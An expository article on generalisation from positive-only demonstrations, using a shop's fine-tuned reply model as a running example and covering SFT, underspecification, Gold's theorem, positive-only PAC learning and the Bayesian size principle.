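# Learning from a Few Good Examples: Generalisation from Positive-Only Demonstrations in Imitation Learning and Fine-Tuning

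## Learning from good examples alone

Learning from positive-only demonstrations means training a machine-learning system on correct examples of a behaviour, with no examples labelled wrong. Each demonstration records an input and what an expert or approved source did with it. Roboticists, for example, record a person steering a robot arm and train the robot to reproduce the movements, which they call imitation learning. Language models are programs that write text by predicting one fragment after another. Developers train them first on a large body of text and then on approved answers.

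A small set of good examples nearly always fits more than one rule, and those rules may lead to different behaviour in situations the examples don't cover.

### Ten replies about shoes

An online shop wants a language model to answer its customers. The manager picks and approves ten replies that staff wrote last month. Each customer had returned a pair of shoes and wanted a refund. All the messages and replies were in English, and every reply opened with an apology, such as: "We are sorry about the boots. We have refunded £60 to your card." Engineers then train the model on these ten message-reply pairs.

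Several rules fit all ten examples. The model could copy the template and fill in the item and the refund amount. It could apologise when a message concerns a refund, and otherwise answer as it did before the training. It could open every reply with an apology. Or it could be considerate to every customer, which for someone with leaking boots means apologising and refunding them promptly. The model's replies would depend on which rule it had learned if one customer complained that a parcel was three days late and another asked for a pancake recipe.

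| Rule | Late parcel | Pancake recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the template | "We are sorry about the parcel. We have refunded £60 to your card." | "We are sorry about the pancakes. We have refunded £60 to your card." |
| Apologise about refunds | The old curt answer: "Status: in transit." | A plain recipe, as before the training |
| Open every reply with an apology | "We are sorry. Status: in transit." | "We are sorry. Take two eggs and some flour." |
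| Be considerate to every customer | An apology for the delay, the parcel's whereabouts and a new date | A friendly recipe, with no apology, since nothing went wrong |

Most people would call the considerate rule the natural one because they know how shops work and why people apologise, but none of that knowledge is in the ten replies. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), a study of models that pick up a task from examples in their prompt, calls demonstrations "ambiguous" when several plausible rules explain them and "identifying" when they single out one. The shoe replies are ambiguous. An eleventh reply, in which a member of staff apologises for a late parcel and says when it will come, would rule out the template and the refund-only rule, but not the considerate rule or the habit of apologising to everybody.

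### Three errors

Suppose the shop wanted an apology whenever something had gone wrong for the customer. Let *I* be the set of messages to which the shop wanted the model to apologise, and *L* the set to which the trained model apologises.

Learned behaviour is **over-specific** when the model fails to apply it somewhere it should, so that part of *I* lies outside *L*. For example, a model might apologise about refunds but send the customer with the late parcel only a status line. Behaviour is **over-general** when the model applies it somewhere it should not, so that part of *L* lies outside *I*. The apology to the person who wanted pancakes is a harmless example, but a £60 refund for a parcel that is only late costs the shop money.

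The remaining error is **reliance on an accidental feature**, where the model ties the behaviour to a property that the examples happen to share but that is unrelated to the reason for the behaviour. Suppose the model apologises whenever a message contains the word "shoes". It then fails to apologise to a customer with a torn handbag and apologises to one who writes to praise her new shoes. The model is over-specific and over-general at once, because *I* and *L* overlap without either containing the other. The ten replies also all happen to be in English. The model might treat English as a condition and be considerate only to customers who write in it, or treat it as part of the behaviour and answer a Spanish message in English.

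Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the name "shortcut feature" for a property that helps on data like the training data but fails on data that differ from them systematically. They also point out that which rule counts as the intended one depends on the observer. A shop whose lawyers allow apologies only in refund cases could have approved the same ten replies, and for that shop the apology about the late parcel would be over-general. Whether a rule is over-general also depends on which behaviour is being judged. The template rule is over-general as a way of paying refunds but over-specific as a way of being considerate, since everyone outside the shoe cases gets a form letter that doesn't address their problem.

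### Two meanings of "narrow"

The ten replies are narrow in two senses. They cover few situations, since all of them are in English and concern refunds for shoes. They also show only one kind of behaviour. Staff apologise and pay every time, and never turn a customer down, ask for a photograph or pass the matter to a colleague.

Data can cover a narrow range of situations but a broad range of behaviour, or the reverse. Ten replies about shoes, hats, late parcels and double charges, in four languages, might all open with an apology. They show that apologies aren't limited to refunds, but a learner can't tell from them whether to apologise to everybody or only to customers with a grievance, because every customer had one. Ten replies about shoe refunds might instead show staff refunding six customers, refusing two who had worn the boots for a year, and asking two for a photograph. A learner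 can infer something about what a refund depends on, but not what to do when a parcel is late. Narrow fine-tuning commonly refers to further training on data from one small domain, format or context, so the term describes the situations covered and doesn't specify how varied the behaviour is.

The two kinds of narrowness often occur together. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a prompt with ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3 and asks the user for any value it lacks. Each expression has exactly two unknowns, so the examples leave out cases where nothing is missing, and therefore never show the computer answering straight away. Both "ask for each missing value" and "ask at least one question before answering" fit the ten dialogues, but only the second rule requires a question for an expression like 6 + 2.

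*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) includes a newer experiment that resembles the shoe replies. A model trains on mathematics questions whose worked solutions all put the final answer in a box, and is then asked about gifts, facts and technical chores. De la Fuente and Conmy count the training as successful if the model boxes those answers too, and they use the boxes as a stand-in for a habit such as a customer-service assistant always naming the company it works for. They note that one would normally not want a box around every answer, and in that case the same behaviour would be over-general.

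### Cloning, fine-tuning and reinforcement

A system's policy is the rule it follows when it acts, which maps each situation to an action or to a probability for every possible action. **Behaviour cloning** means learning a policy by predicting the expert's action from the situation, as in ordinary supervised learning. The engineer records pairs of situation and action, then adjusts the policy's parameters until its actions differ as little as possible from the expert's, on average over the recordings. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists two assumptions behind the method: the expert acts optimally, and the demonstrations reveal the right action for any given situation. In the shoe case, the manager's approval stands in for optimality, but the second assumption is doubtful.

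**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) is further training of a pretrained language model to raise the probability of given responses. One can regard it as behaviour cloning for text. The situation is a prompt *x*, here the customer's message, and the action is the approved reply *y*, a sequence of *T* tokens (words or pieces of words) numbered *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) defines for a single example. Written out token by token, it is

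$$\mathrm{loss}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big].$$

Here *p* with the subscript θ is the probability the model gives when its parameters are θ, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the demonstrated reply. Because the model writes one token at a time, that probability is a product of one factor per token, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If the model gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole reply has probability 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. If training raises the second factor to 0.9, the reply's probability rises to about 0.65 and the loss falls to about 0.43. The loss for a collection of demonstrations is the average over the examples, as *SoFT* (2026) defines it. According to Lambert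 (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this is the same loss used in pretraining, except that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write replies and not customers' messages.

Each term in the sum is for an approved reply to one of the ten messages, so the sum includes no messages about late parcels and no bad replies. A rude answer to a refund request becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. Training affects replies to messages outside the data only through the shared parameters, which it moves in small steps against the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest).

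**Reinforcement learning** (RL) trains a model on its own attempts, using a score that makes good attempts more likely and may make bad ones less likely. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with supervised learning because nobody tells the learner which action to take, so it has to find out by trial and error. Lambert's simplest illustration is a thermostat that gets one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds it learns to heat a cold room without ever seeing a demonstration.

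With RL, the shop's model would draft replies and a judge would score them. A low score for a draft that blames the customer would provide information that positive-only data lack. According to Lambert, fine-tuning gives the model specific replies to learn, while RL from human feedback, which bases the score on people's preferences, also shows it which kinds of reply to avoid. The scores still cover only the messages that come up in training. If all of those concern shoe refunds, even correct scores don't settle how the model will reply to a message about a late parcel. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the general point that a model trained to optimise an objective may pursue a proxy for it instead.

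All of these methods search a limited set of rules, called the learner's **hypothesis class**. For a neural network of fixed design, each setting of the parameters gives one rule, and all possible settings together give the class. Gold's theorem, from 1967, concerns how rich the class can be before positive examples are no longer enough.

It also matters whether the rules in the class describe what the demonstrator does or which answers are correct. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. The difference is large when a question has many good answers. Suppose each of the shop's ten messages has three acceptable replies, and staff pick evenly among one, two or all three of them. There are then seven possible habits per message and 7¹⁰ combinations, about 282 million, all compatible with a single rule of correctness. The distinction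 also affects what an example can refute. If a member of staff sends out a pancake recipe without an apology, that refutes the claim that staff always apologise, but not the claim that an apology would have been acceptable.

### Why a held-out test cannot tell the errors apart

The usual way to check a trained model is to test it on data held back from training. Say the shop gathers 1,000 approved replies about shoe refunds, trains on 800 of them chosen at random, and uses the other 200 as a test, counting an answer as right if it apologises and pays. Because the split is random, both parts follow the same distribution, and machine-learning researchers call the test i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Such a test catches overfitting, in which a model has memorised the 800 training replies but can't answer a new customer.

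Every rule from the shoe case produces an apology and a refund for each of the 200 messages, so a model scores 100 per cent even if it will turn out to be over-specific, over-general or reliant on the word "shoes". Testing more held-out replies would only make the estimate of that score more precise, and the rules would still be tied. A few stray cases would hardly help. If one message in a thousand concerned a late parcel, a model that failed on every late parcel would still score 99.9 per cent.

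Geirhos and colleagues make the same argument with pictures of stars and moons. In their training set, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, the moons are in the other two corners, and the moons are smaller. A network could sort the pictures by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, and more pictures made the same way won't show which it is doing. Pictures in which the sizes vary at random would show whether it is counting pixels.

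The general name for this problem is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to a training procedure that can return many different predictors with about the same error on held-out data. If the procedure responds only to that error, its choice among them is arbitrary. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines the degree of underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the accidental feature improves the score. For example, doctors sometimes draw in ink around a skin lesion that they judge to be cancerous. A program that uses the ink will do better on such photographs than one that ignores it, but will lose that advantage on photographs without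 ink. In the shoe case, by contrast, the intended rule is as accurate as the others.

Breaking the tie requires inputs from another source. **Distribution shift** is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the inputs it meets in testing or use. An **out-of-distribution** test uses inputs that differ systematically from the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. In the first, a tester splits existing data into groups and compares the scores, for example on messages about boots and messages about sandals, though this works only for groups that the data contain. In the second, the tester collects a new dataset. Messages about late parcels would show whether the model apologises too narrowly, and recipe requests would show whether it apologises too broadly. In the third, the tester changes one detail of a message and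 checks whether the reply changes. Swapping "shoes" for "handbag" in a complaint would expose a model that depends on the word "shoes". Each of these tests can detect only the problems its designer thought to look for.

They also come after the model has already learned a rule. Training stops at some setting of the parameters, and that setting amounts to one of the many rules that fit the examples. Shah and colleagues attribute which rule the model learns to its inductive biases and to chance, such as the random values from which training starts. An inductive bias is an assumption built into the learner, either by the design of the network or by the procedure that adjusts the parameters. A pretrained language model also starts with what it has absorbed from earlier text, which includes many letters from polite shop assistants, and that could influence the result more than ten replies about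 shoes.

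## Which rules can be learned from positive examples

Correct examples can identify a rule only if the learner's hypothesis class excludes certain competing rules. In a 1967 paper on language learning, E. Mark Gold gave the first precise account of when this is possible. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the four decades of research that followed.

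### Gold's theorem

In Gold's model, a language is a set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English. The learner is given a class of possible languages, one of which is the target. It receives strings from the target one at a time, in any order and with any number of repeats, and every string in the target eventually appears. Gold calls such a sequence a text. After each string, the learner guesses a language. It identifies the target in the limit if, after finitely many changes, it settles permanently on the right language, though it need not detect that it has settled. A class is identifiable if a single learner can do this on every text for every language in the class.

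The class of all finite languages is identifiable. The learner can guess the set of strings it has seen so far, which is correct once every string in the target language has appeared. Gold proved that adding a single infinite language to this class makes it unidentifiable.

To see why, let the infinite language *L* consist of the strings *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on, and suppose some learner could identify the whole class. An adversary can then build a text that defeats it:

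1. Repeat *w*₁. This is a text for the finite language {*w*₁}, so at some point the learner must guess {*w*₁}.
2. From then on, alternate *w*₁ and *w*₂. The whole sequence is now a text for {*w*₁, *w*₂}, so at some point the learner must guess that.
3. Bring in *w*₃ in the same way, then *w*₄, and continue through every string in *L*.

The finished sequence contains every string in *L* and no others, so it is a text for *L*, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often on it. If the learner had stayed with *L* at some stage, say while seeing only *w*₁ and *w*₂, it would have failed to learn {*w*₁, *w*₂}.

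Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives the same argument for any class that contains an infinite chain of languages, each inside the next, plus a language made up of all their strings. He stresses that it applies to any learner, whatever its memory, biases or strategy. Whether a class can be identified depends on how its languages overlap, not on how complex they are. A class with just one language, however complex, can be identified by a learner that always guesses that language, and an infinite class in which no two languages share a string can be identified from the first example. Many familiar classes contain both such a chain and the combined language, including the regular languages (those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise), so they can't be identified from positive examples.

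Negative examples remove the obstacle. Suppose the learner receives every possible string, each labelled as inside or outside the target. It can guess *L* until a label disagrees with *L*, then switch to guessing the set of strings labelled as inside so far. If the target is finite, some string of *L* lies outside it, and that string will eventually arrive with a negative label. Positive examples of {*w*₁, *w*₂} could never rule out *L*, because they all belong to *L* too. In the shoe example, one reply marked as a needless apology would refute the rule "apologise to everybody".

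### Tell-tales and the smallest fitting language

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which classes of languages Gold's result does not rule out. Her condition requires each language *L* in the class to have a **tell-tale**, a finite set *T* of its strings such that no other language in the class contains *T* and is a subset of *L*. Once the learner has seen all of *T*, it can safely guess *L*, because the target cannot be a proper subset of *L*. In Gold's class the infinite language has no tell-tale, since any finite set of its strings is itself a smaller language in the class. A computable learner also needs a procedure that lists the strings in each tell-tale, though the procedure need not indicate when the list is complete.

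A simple class that meets the condition has one language for each whole number: the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3, and so on. The number 6 alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because the only other languages that contain it are the multiples of 1, 2 and 3, which are all larger. A learner that sees 12 can guess the multiples of 12. If 18 comes next, it can move to the multiples of 6, and if 9 follows, to the multiples of 3. Positive examples are enough here even though the class and every language in it are infinite. Angluin also proved that a class is identifiable whenever each string belongs to only finitely many of its languages. This class meets that condition too, and 12, for example, belongs to six of its languages.

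A small change to a class of languages can determine whether it is identifiable from positive examples. Lange and colleagues describe languages built from patterns of letters in which some blocks may repeat. The class is identifiable if each of these blocks must appear at least once, but if blocks can also appear zero times, it is not identifiable for alphabets of two or more letters.

The learner of multiples follows the **subset principle**, which is to guess the smallest language in the class that fits the data. Several linguists proposed this principle because positive examples will eventually contradict a guess that is too small, but never one that is too large. However, Lange and colleagues give a class that a computer can identify in the limit only if it sometimes guesses a language that is too large.

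For each program *k* in a numbered list of computer programs, the class contains an infinite language whose strings are *k* copies of the letter *a* followed by any number of *b*'s. If program *k* halts after *h* steps when run on its own number, the class also contains finite versions that cap the number of *b*'s at *h*, *h* − 1, and so on down to 1. One successful learner guesses the infinite language while running program *k* in the background. If the program halts, the learner switches to the smallest version that fits the examples, even though no example has contradicted its earlier guess.

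Suppose a learner never guesses an over-general language, and that after seeing strings with up to *n* *b*'s it guesses a language with longer strings. That guess would be over-general if the version stopping at *n* were in the class, so the program must either halt before step *n* or run forever. Running it for *n* steps shows which. If the program never halts, the target is the infinite language, so the learner must eventually make such a guess. The learner could therefore be used to decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved no computer can do.

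### What follows for children

Children seem to learn to speak with little correction, and many writers have cited Gold's theorem as evidence that children are born with knowledge that narrows the possible languages. Johnson argues that this confuses two kinds of success. Gold's learner must find the exact language from any text, however contrived, but has unlimited time. A child learns from normal speech and may end up with a language slightly different from its parents', but has to finish within a few years. Johnson cites an estimate that this takes about 4.28 million sentences.

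If Gold's standard set a fixed deadline, almost nothing would be learnable. A learner could not tell even two overlapping languages apart, because a speaker could use only the shared sentences until the deadline had passed. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can produce every truth of arithmetic but doesn't stop people from making useful calculators. Gold's theorem therefore leaves open whether children have innate knowledge of grammar. It does rule out the reply that a child could make up for the lack of correction by noticing which sentences never occur, because the proof also applies to learners that do this. Bayesian replies to Gold instead assume that the sentences are a random sample. A program that only has to produce new valid sentences, without identifying the language, also has an easier task.

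### Samples from inside, errors everywhere

The statistical version of the problem replaces the adversary's text with random samples and accepts an answer that is nearly right. It belongs to a framework called **PAC learning**, for "probably approximately correct", which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Suppose requests reach the shop according to a probability distribution *D*, and let the target *ℓ* be the set of requests that deserve a refund. The learner sees *n* independent requests drawn from *D* restricted to *ℓ*, so every example is a deserving one. It returns a set *h*, and its error is measured on all requests:

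$$\mathrm{err}(h) = D(h \setminus \ell) + D(\ell \setminus h).$$

The first term is the over-general error, the share of all requests that the learner wrongly accepts. The second is the over-specific error, the share it wrongly rejects. A class is learnable if, for every tolerance *ε* and failure probability *δ*, some sample size guarantees an error of at most *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The same sample size must work for every distribution and every target in the class.

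The rule "refund everything" fits any sample of deserving requests but is wrong about every undeserving one. The **closure learner** goes to the other extreme. It finds every rule in its hypothesis class that fits the examples and accepts only the points that all of those rules accept. This set of points is called the closure of the sample. For example, if the class consists of rules of the form "multiples of n" and the examples are 12 and 18, the closure is the multiples of 6. If the target rule is in the class, the closure contains only points that the target accepts, so the learner never wrongly accepts a point. How far the closure extends beyond the examples depends on the class. If the class contained every possible set of messages, the closure of ten messages would be those ten messages, and the learner would only have memorised them.

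The closure learner works best on rules that form rectangles. Suppose the shop refunds a pair of shoes if the price lies between two limits and the number of days since delivery lies between two others. On a chart of price against days, the requests that qualify fill a rectangle. The learner isn't given the limits, and its closure is the smallest rectangle that contains all the examples.

To bound the error, start at the left edge of the true rectangle and widen a strip inwards until it holds a share *ε*/4 of all requests. Do the same from the other three edges. (If the whole rectangle holds less than *ε*, no bound is needed, because even rejecting everything would be accurate enough.) If at least one example falls in each strip, the learned rectangle reaches into all four, and everything it misses lies within the strips, which together hold at most *ε*. A strip that holds *ε*/4 of all requests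 holds at least that share of the deserving ones, so *n* examples all miss it with probability at most (1 − *ε*/4)ⁿ. For the four strips together,

$$\Pr[\text{some strip has no example}] \le 4\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)^n \le 4e^{-\varepsilon n/4}.$$

The right-hand side is at most *δ* when

$$n \ge \frac{4}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}.$$

For *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05 this is 40 × ln 80, or about 175.3, so 176 examples are enough for an error of at most 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 examples the bound on the error falls to about 1.8 per cent. With ten examples it is about 175 per cent, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

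This learner errs only by being too specific. It refuses some deserving customers near the edges but never pays an undeserving one. New examples can only enlarge the learned rectangle, so they can't increase the error. More features require more examples, because a box in *d* dimensions has 2*d* sides. Replacing each 4 in the formula with 2*d* gives 2,674 examples for 20 features at the same tolerance.

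The guarantee also requires the true rule to be a rectangle. Suppose the shop refunds cheap shoes for 30 days but expensive ones for only seven. The valid requests then form an L-shape, and the smallest rectangle around them includes expensive shoes returned after 29 days. The closure learner would refund those, and no further positive example would correct this error.

### Why half-planes fail

A half-plane is everything on one side of a straight line. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) gives half-planes as a standard example of a class that can't be learned from positive examples alone, even though a half-plane looks simpler than a rectangle. Suppose a million points are spaced evenly around a circle and a learner sees 100 examples.

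In one situation, the target half-plane covers the whole circle and every point is equally likely. To keep its error below 10 per cent, the learner has to accept more than 900,000 points, nearly all of them unseen. In a second situation, the line cuts off a single point *x*, half of all requests fall on *x*, and the rest are spread evenly over the other points. The learner still sees 100 examples scattered around the circle. A learner that does well in the first situation accepts most unseen points, so for some choice of *x* it will usually accept *x*, and its error will be 50 per cent. More examples don't help, because the circle could also have more points. The closure learner accepts only points in the closure of its examples, which here is the smallest convex shape around them. On the circle, that shape contains no points except the 100 examples, so the closure learner avoids the false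 positive in the second situation but fails in the first.

The general test for whether a class is learnable uses its **VC dimension**, which measures the class's flexibility. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of marking each point "in" or "out", some rule in the class produces those marks. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. Half-planes can shatter three points at the corners of a triangle but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. Upright rectangles can shatter four points arranged as a diamond. Their VC dimension is 4 because they can't shatter any set of five: any upright rectangle containing the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points also contains the fifth.

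With both positive and negative examples, a class of rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, so half-planes are learnable. With positive examples alone, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension stays finite after all finite intersections of its rules are added. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to a 1989 thesis by Gereb-Graus. Axis-aligned rectangles remain learnable because two overlapping rectangles intersect in another rectangle, which keeps the dimension at 4. Intersections of half-planes include every convex polygon, and convex polygons can pick out any subset of any number of points on a circle. Their VC dimension is therefore infinite, so half-planes can't be learned from positive examples alone.

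### When the answer must belong to the class

The condition on intersections assumes that the learner may return a set outside its class of rules, since closures often fall outside the class. A **proper** learner has to return a rule from the class, and an **improper** one need not. In ordinary PAC learning, the same classes are learnable either way, but Ben-David and colleagues prove that some classes can be learned from positive examples alone only by an improper learner.

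Suppose a shop has one of two policies: to refund shoes and hats, or to refund shoes and bags. Every example the learner sees is a pair of shoes. An improper learner can decide to refund only shoes, which is safe. A proper learner has to choose one of the two policies. Whether it chooses hats or bags, the shop may never refund that item, and half of all requests may be for it. If the learner chooses at random, it still has at least an even chance of a 50 per cent error in one of the two cases, and seeing more examples of shoes doesn't help.

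Randomness does help when there are many policies. Suppose a shop refunds shoes and one other product from an endless catalogue. A learner that has seen only shoes can pick the other product at random from 200 candidates. Any particular product then has at most a 1-in-200 chance of being chosen wrongly, so on average the learner wrongly refunds at most 0.5 per cent of requests. The chance that it wrongly refunds more than 10 per cent is at most one in twenty. A deterministic learner picks the same product every time it sees the same number of shoes. If half of all requests are for that product and the shop doesn't refund it, the error is 50 per cent. Ben-David and colleagues prove that some classes have a randomised proper learner but no deterministic one. They also show that the learner needs few random bits (about eight to choose among 200 products).

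Their full condition for a randomised proper learner has two parts. The class must have finite VC dimension, and every sample must have a bounded-length list of rules that fit it, few of which include any given point outside the closure. The second part, which they call uniform exterior separability, holds for the endless catalogue but not for the pair of policies about hats and bags.

In ordinary PAC learning, if a class is learnable, any method that returns a rule fitting the examples will learn it. This guarantee also fails when the examples are all positive. Ben-David and colleagues construct a class that, in the shop example, has three kinds of policy: refund shoes only, refund hats only, or refund shoes, hats and one further product. A deterministic learner can learn this class by using the number of shoes in the sample, which varies from sample to sample, to choose the further product.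 If only a few of the examples are hats, the learner ignores them and returns "shoes only".

To learn some sets of rules, a deterministic learner has to ignore rare examples. Suppose one deserving request in *n* is for a hat. A sample of *n* then contains exactly one hat about 37 per cent of the time. A deterministic learner that always fits its examples must respond to that sample by choosing a rule that refunds shoes, hats and one further product. It chooses the same further product every time it sees that sample. If half of all requests are for that product and the shop actually refunds a different one, the learner's error is at least 50 per cent. A learner that ignores the hat wrongly refuses only one deserving request in *n*. The theorem applies only to deterministic learners, since a randomised one could fit every example and still vary the further product.

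### A question the axioms leave open

In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) ask which classes have a deterministic proper learner. They show that, for one particular class of VC dimension two, whether such a learner exists is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory on which mathematicians base most of their work. This means the axioms can neither prove nor refute that the learner exists.

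The domain of that class consists of a very large infinite set *A* and a list of extra points *b*₁, *b*₂, *b*₃, …, called markers. Each rule accepts either a single point or the whole of *A* plus one marker. A sample with two different points from *A* has *A* as its closure, but *A* alone isn't a rule. The learner therefore has to add a marker that may be wrong, and to be safe it must vary the marker from sample to sample. Whether it can vary the marker enough depends on how many real numbers there are, which ZFC doesn't settle. If there are at least as many real numbers as points in *A*, the learner can tag each point with its own real number and use the tags to spread its choices. If the generalised continuum hypothesis holds, *A* is too large for this. For any sample size, *A* then has an infinite subset on which the learner either always picks the same marker or always returns a single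 point, and both lead to large errors.

Both situations are consistent with ZFC, provided ZFC is consistent. A randomised learner for the same class provably exists in either case. The size of *A* is ℵ_ω, the smallest infinity above all of ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers. For any smaller domain, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra give an exact condition for a deterministic proper learner to exist, and this result holds in ZFC. The set of all possible text messages has size ℵ₀, so the independence result doesn't affect any learner of text.

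### Unlabelled data and smoothness

A learner often has other data besides its positive examples. The shop, for example, has an inbox full of requests that nobody has judged. Learning from both positive examples and unjudged data like this is called **positive-unlabelled learning**, and it can succeed where learning from positive examples alone fails. In the half-plane problem, about half of the unlabelled requests would fall on the point *x*, while none of the 100 positive examples did, which is strong evidence that *x* lies outside the target.

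A common method is to treat all the unlabelled requests as negative and choose the rule with the fewest errors. This works if the inbox is a fair sample of what the shop receives, even though some of the unlabelled requests deserve refunds. Suppose a quarter of all requests deserve a refund. Any kind of deserving request is then four times as common among the positive examples as in the inbox. If there are as many positive examples as unlabelled requests, each kind of deserving request has four positive labels for every false negative one. The rule with the fewest errors therefore accepts those requests and rejects the undeserving ones, which have only negative labels.

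Lee and colleagues point out that the method can go wrong if the unlabelled data come from a different distribution. If the inbox dates from a snowy month when boot requests were ten times as common as usual, there will be ten negative labels for boots to every four positive ones. The best rule on those data rejects boots, even though the shop refunds them.

Lee and colleagues replace the requirement of a fair sample with a weaker one, called **smoothness**. Let *D*\* be the true distribution of requests and *D* the distribution of the unlabelled ones. In its simplest form, the assumption is that every set *S* of requests satisfies

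$$D^*(S) \le \frac{1}{\sigma}\,D(S)$$

for some known *σ* between 0 and 1. If *σ* is one half, no kind of request is more than twice as common in reality as in the unlabelled data. This holds, for example, if half of the inbox is a fair sample and the other half is junk. It excludes the hard half-plane case unless *x* is also common in the unlabelled data, where the learner can notice it.

Under this assumption, every class with finite VC dimension becomes learnable, including half-planes. Halving the tolerated error roughly quadruples the number of samples required. The learner looks for a rule that accepts nearly all the positive examples and as few unlabelled ones as possible, without treating the unlabelled ones as negative. It then repeats the search on the regions where the earlier rules might be wrong, and accepts a request only if all the resulting rules accept it. The final rule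 is usually improper, and Lee and colleagues show that no proper learner can match the result for every class. Last year's inbox could meet the assumption for the shop even if the mix of requests has changed since, but not if customers now write about a product the shop didn't sell then.

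## How a probabilistic learner extends a few examples

The results for Gold's learner and the closure learner have to hold for every target in the class. A **Bayesian learner** instead starts with a probability for each rule, called its **prior**. It multiplies each prior by the rule's **likelihood**, the probability that the rule would produce the examples, then rescales the products to add up to one. This gives each rule's **posterior** probability. The learner can come to prefer one rule to another even when both fit all the examples.

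### The size principle

In 1999 the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum introduced the number game to study this kind of learning. A computer program produces whole numbers between 1 and 100 by a hidden rule. The player sees a few of them and judges which other numbers the program would produce. Suppose the player sees 16, 8, 2 and 64. The rule "powers of two from 2 to 64" fits and covers six numbers. The rule "even numbers up to 100" also fits, but covers 50.

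Suppose the program picks each number at random from the set *h* that its rule accepts, with repeats allowed. If the set has |*h*| members, the program produces any particular one with probability 1/|*h*|. The probabilities of *n* independent picks multiply, so the likelihood of the examples *X* is

$$p(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

if every example belongs to *h*, and zero otherwise. Among rules that fit, a smaller one therefore has a higher likelihood, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, trace this **size principle** to work by Tenenbaum and Griffiths in 2001.

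The number 16 alone has a likelihood of 1/6 under "powers of two" and 1/50 under "even numbers", a ratio of about 8.3. Each further example multiplies the ratio by 8.3.

| Examples seen | Likelihood ratio, powers of two to even numbers | Probability that 24 belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.3 | 10.7% |
| 16, 8 | 69 | 1.4% |
| 16, 8, 2 | 579 | 0.17% |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 4,823 | 0.02% |

The last column applies when these are the only two rules and they have equal priors. To judge a new number, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the rules that include it. For 24, the sum is just the posterior probability of "even numbers", the only rule that includes it.

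Four even numbers picked at random would all be powers of two about once in 4,800 tries. Psychologists call this a suspicious coincidence. When examples are sampled at random, the absence of 10 and 38 is evidence that the rule excludes them. In Gold's model, the learner could conclude nothing from their absence, because an adversary could hold them back indefinitely.

### When the prior outweighs size

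The ratio of two posteriors is the ratio of the priors times the ratio of the likelihoods. If a player starts the game thinking "even numbers" is 10,000 times as likely as "powers of two", "even numbers" is still about twice as likely after four examples that are powers of two. After a fifth such example, "powers of two" is about four times as likely as "even numbers".

The prior also keeps a learner from simply memorising the examples. The rule "16, 8, 2, 64 and nothing else" covers only four numbers, while "powers of two" covers six, so the four examples are about five times as likely under the list, a ratio of (6/4)⁴. A learner with no initial preference would therefore choose the list. If it initially considers "powers of two" 20 times as likely as the list, it will generalise to 4 and 32. But if ten picks produce only those same four numbers, the likelihood ratio grows to about 58, which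 outweighs the prior.

Muggleton (1997), in *Learning from Positive Data*, combined size and prior to prove that a Bayesian learner can reach a low average error without negative examples. In his model, a teacher picks a target rule at random according to the prior *P* and then draws *m* examples from the cases that the rule accepts. The learner knows *P* and the distribution *D* of all cases. It chooses the fitting rule *H* with the highest value of

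$$\ln P(H) + m \ln \frac{1}{D(H)},$$

where *D*(*H*) is the share of all cases that *H* accepts. This share takes the place of |*h*| when some cases are more common than others.

If the chosen rule accepts a larger share of cases than the true rule *T*, every example counts against it, so it must have a higher prior than *T*. Muggleton assumes that no rule accepts more than half of all cases. The chosen rule's share then exceeds the true rule's by at most −ln *P*(*T*)/(2*m*) after *m* examples, provided the true rule is among those the learner considers. With a prior of one in a thousand for the true rule and 100 examples, the limit is about 3.5 percentage points.

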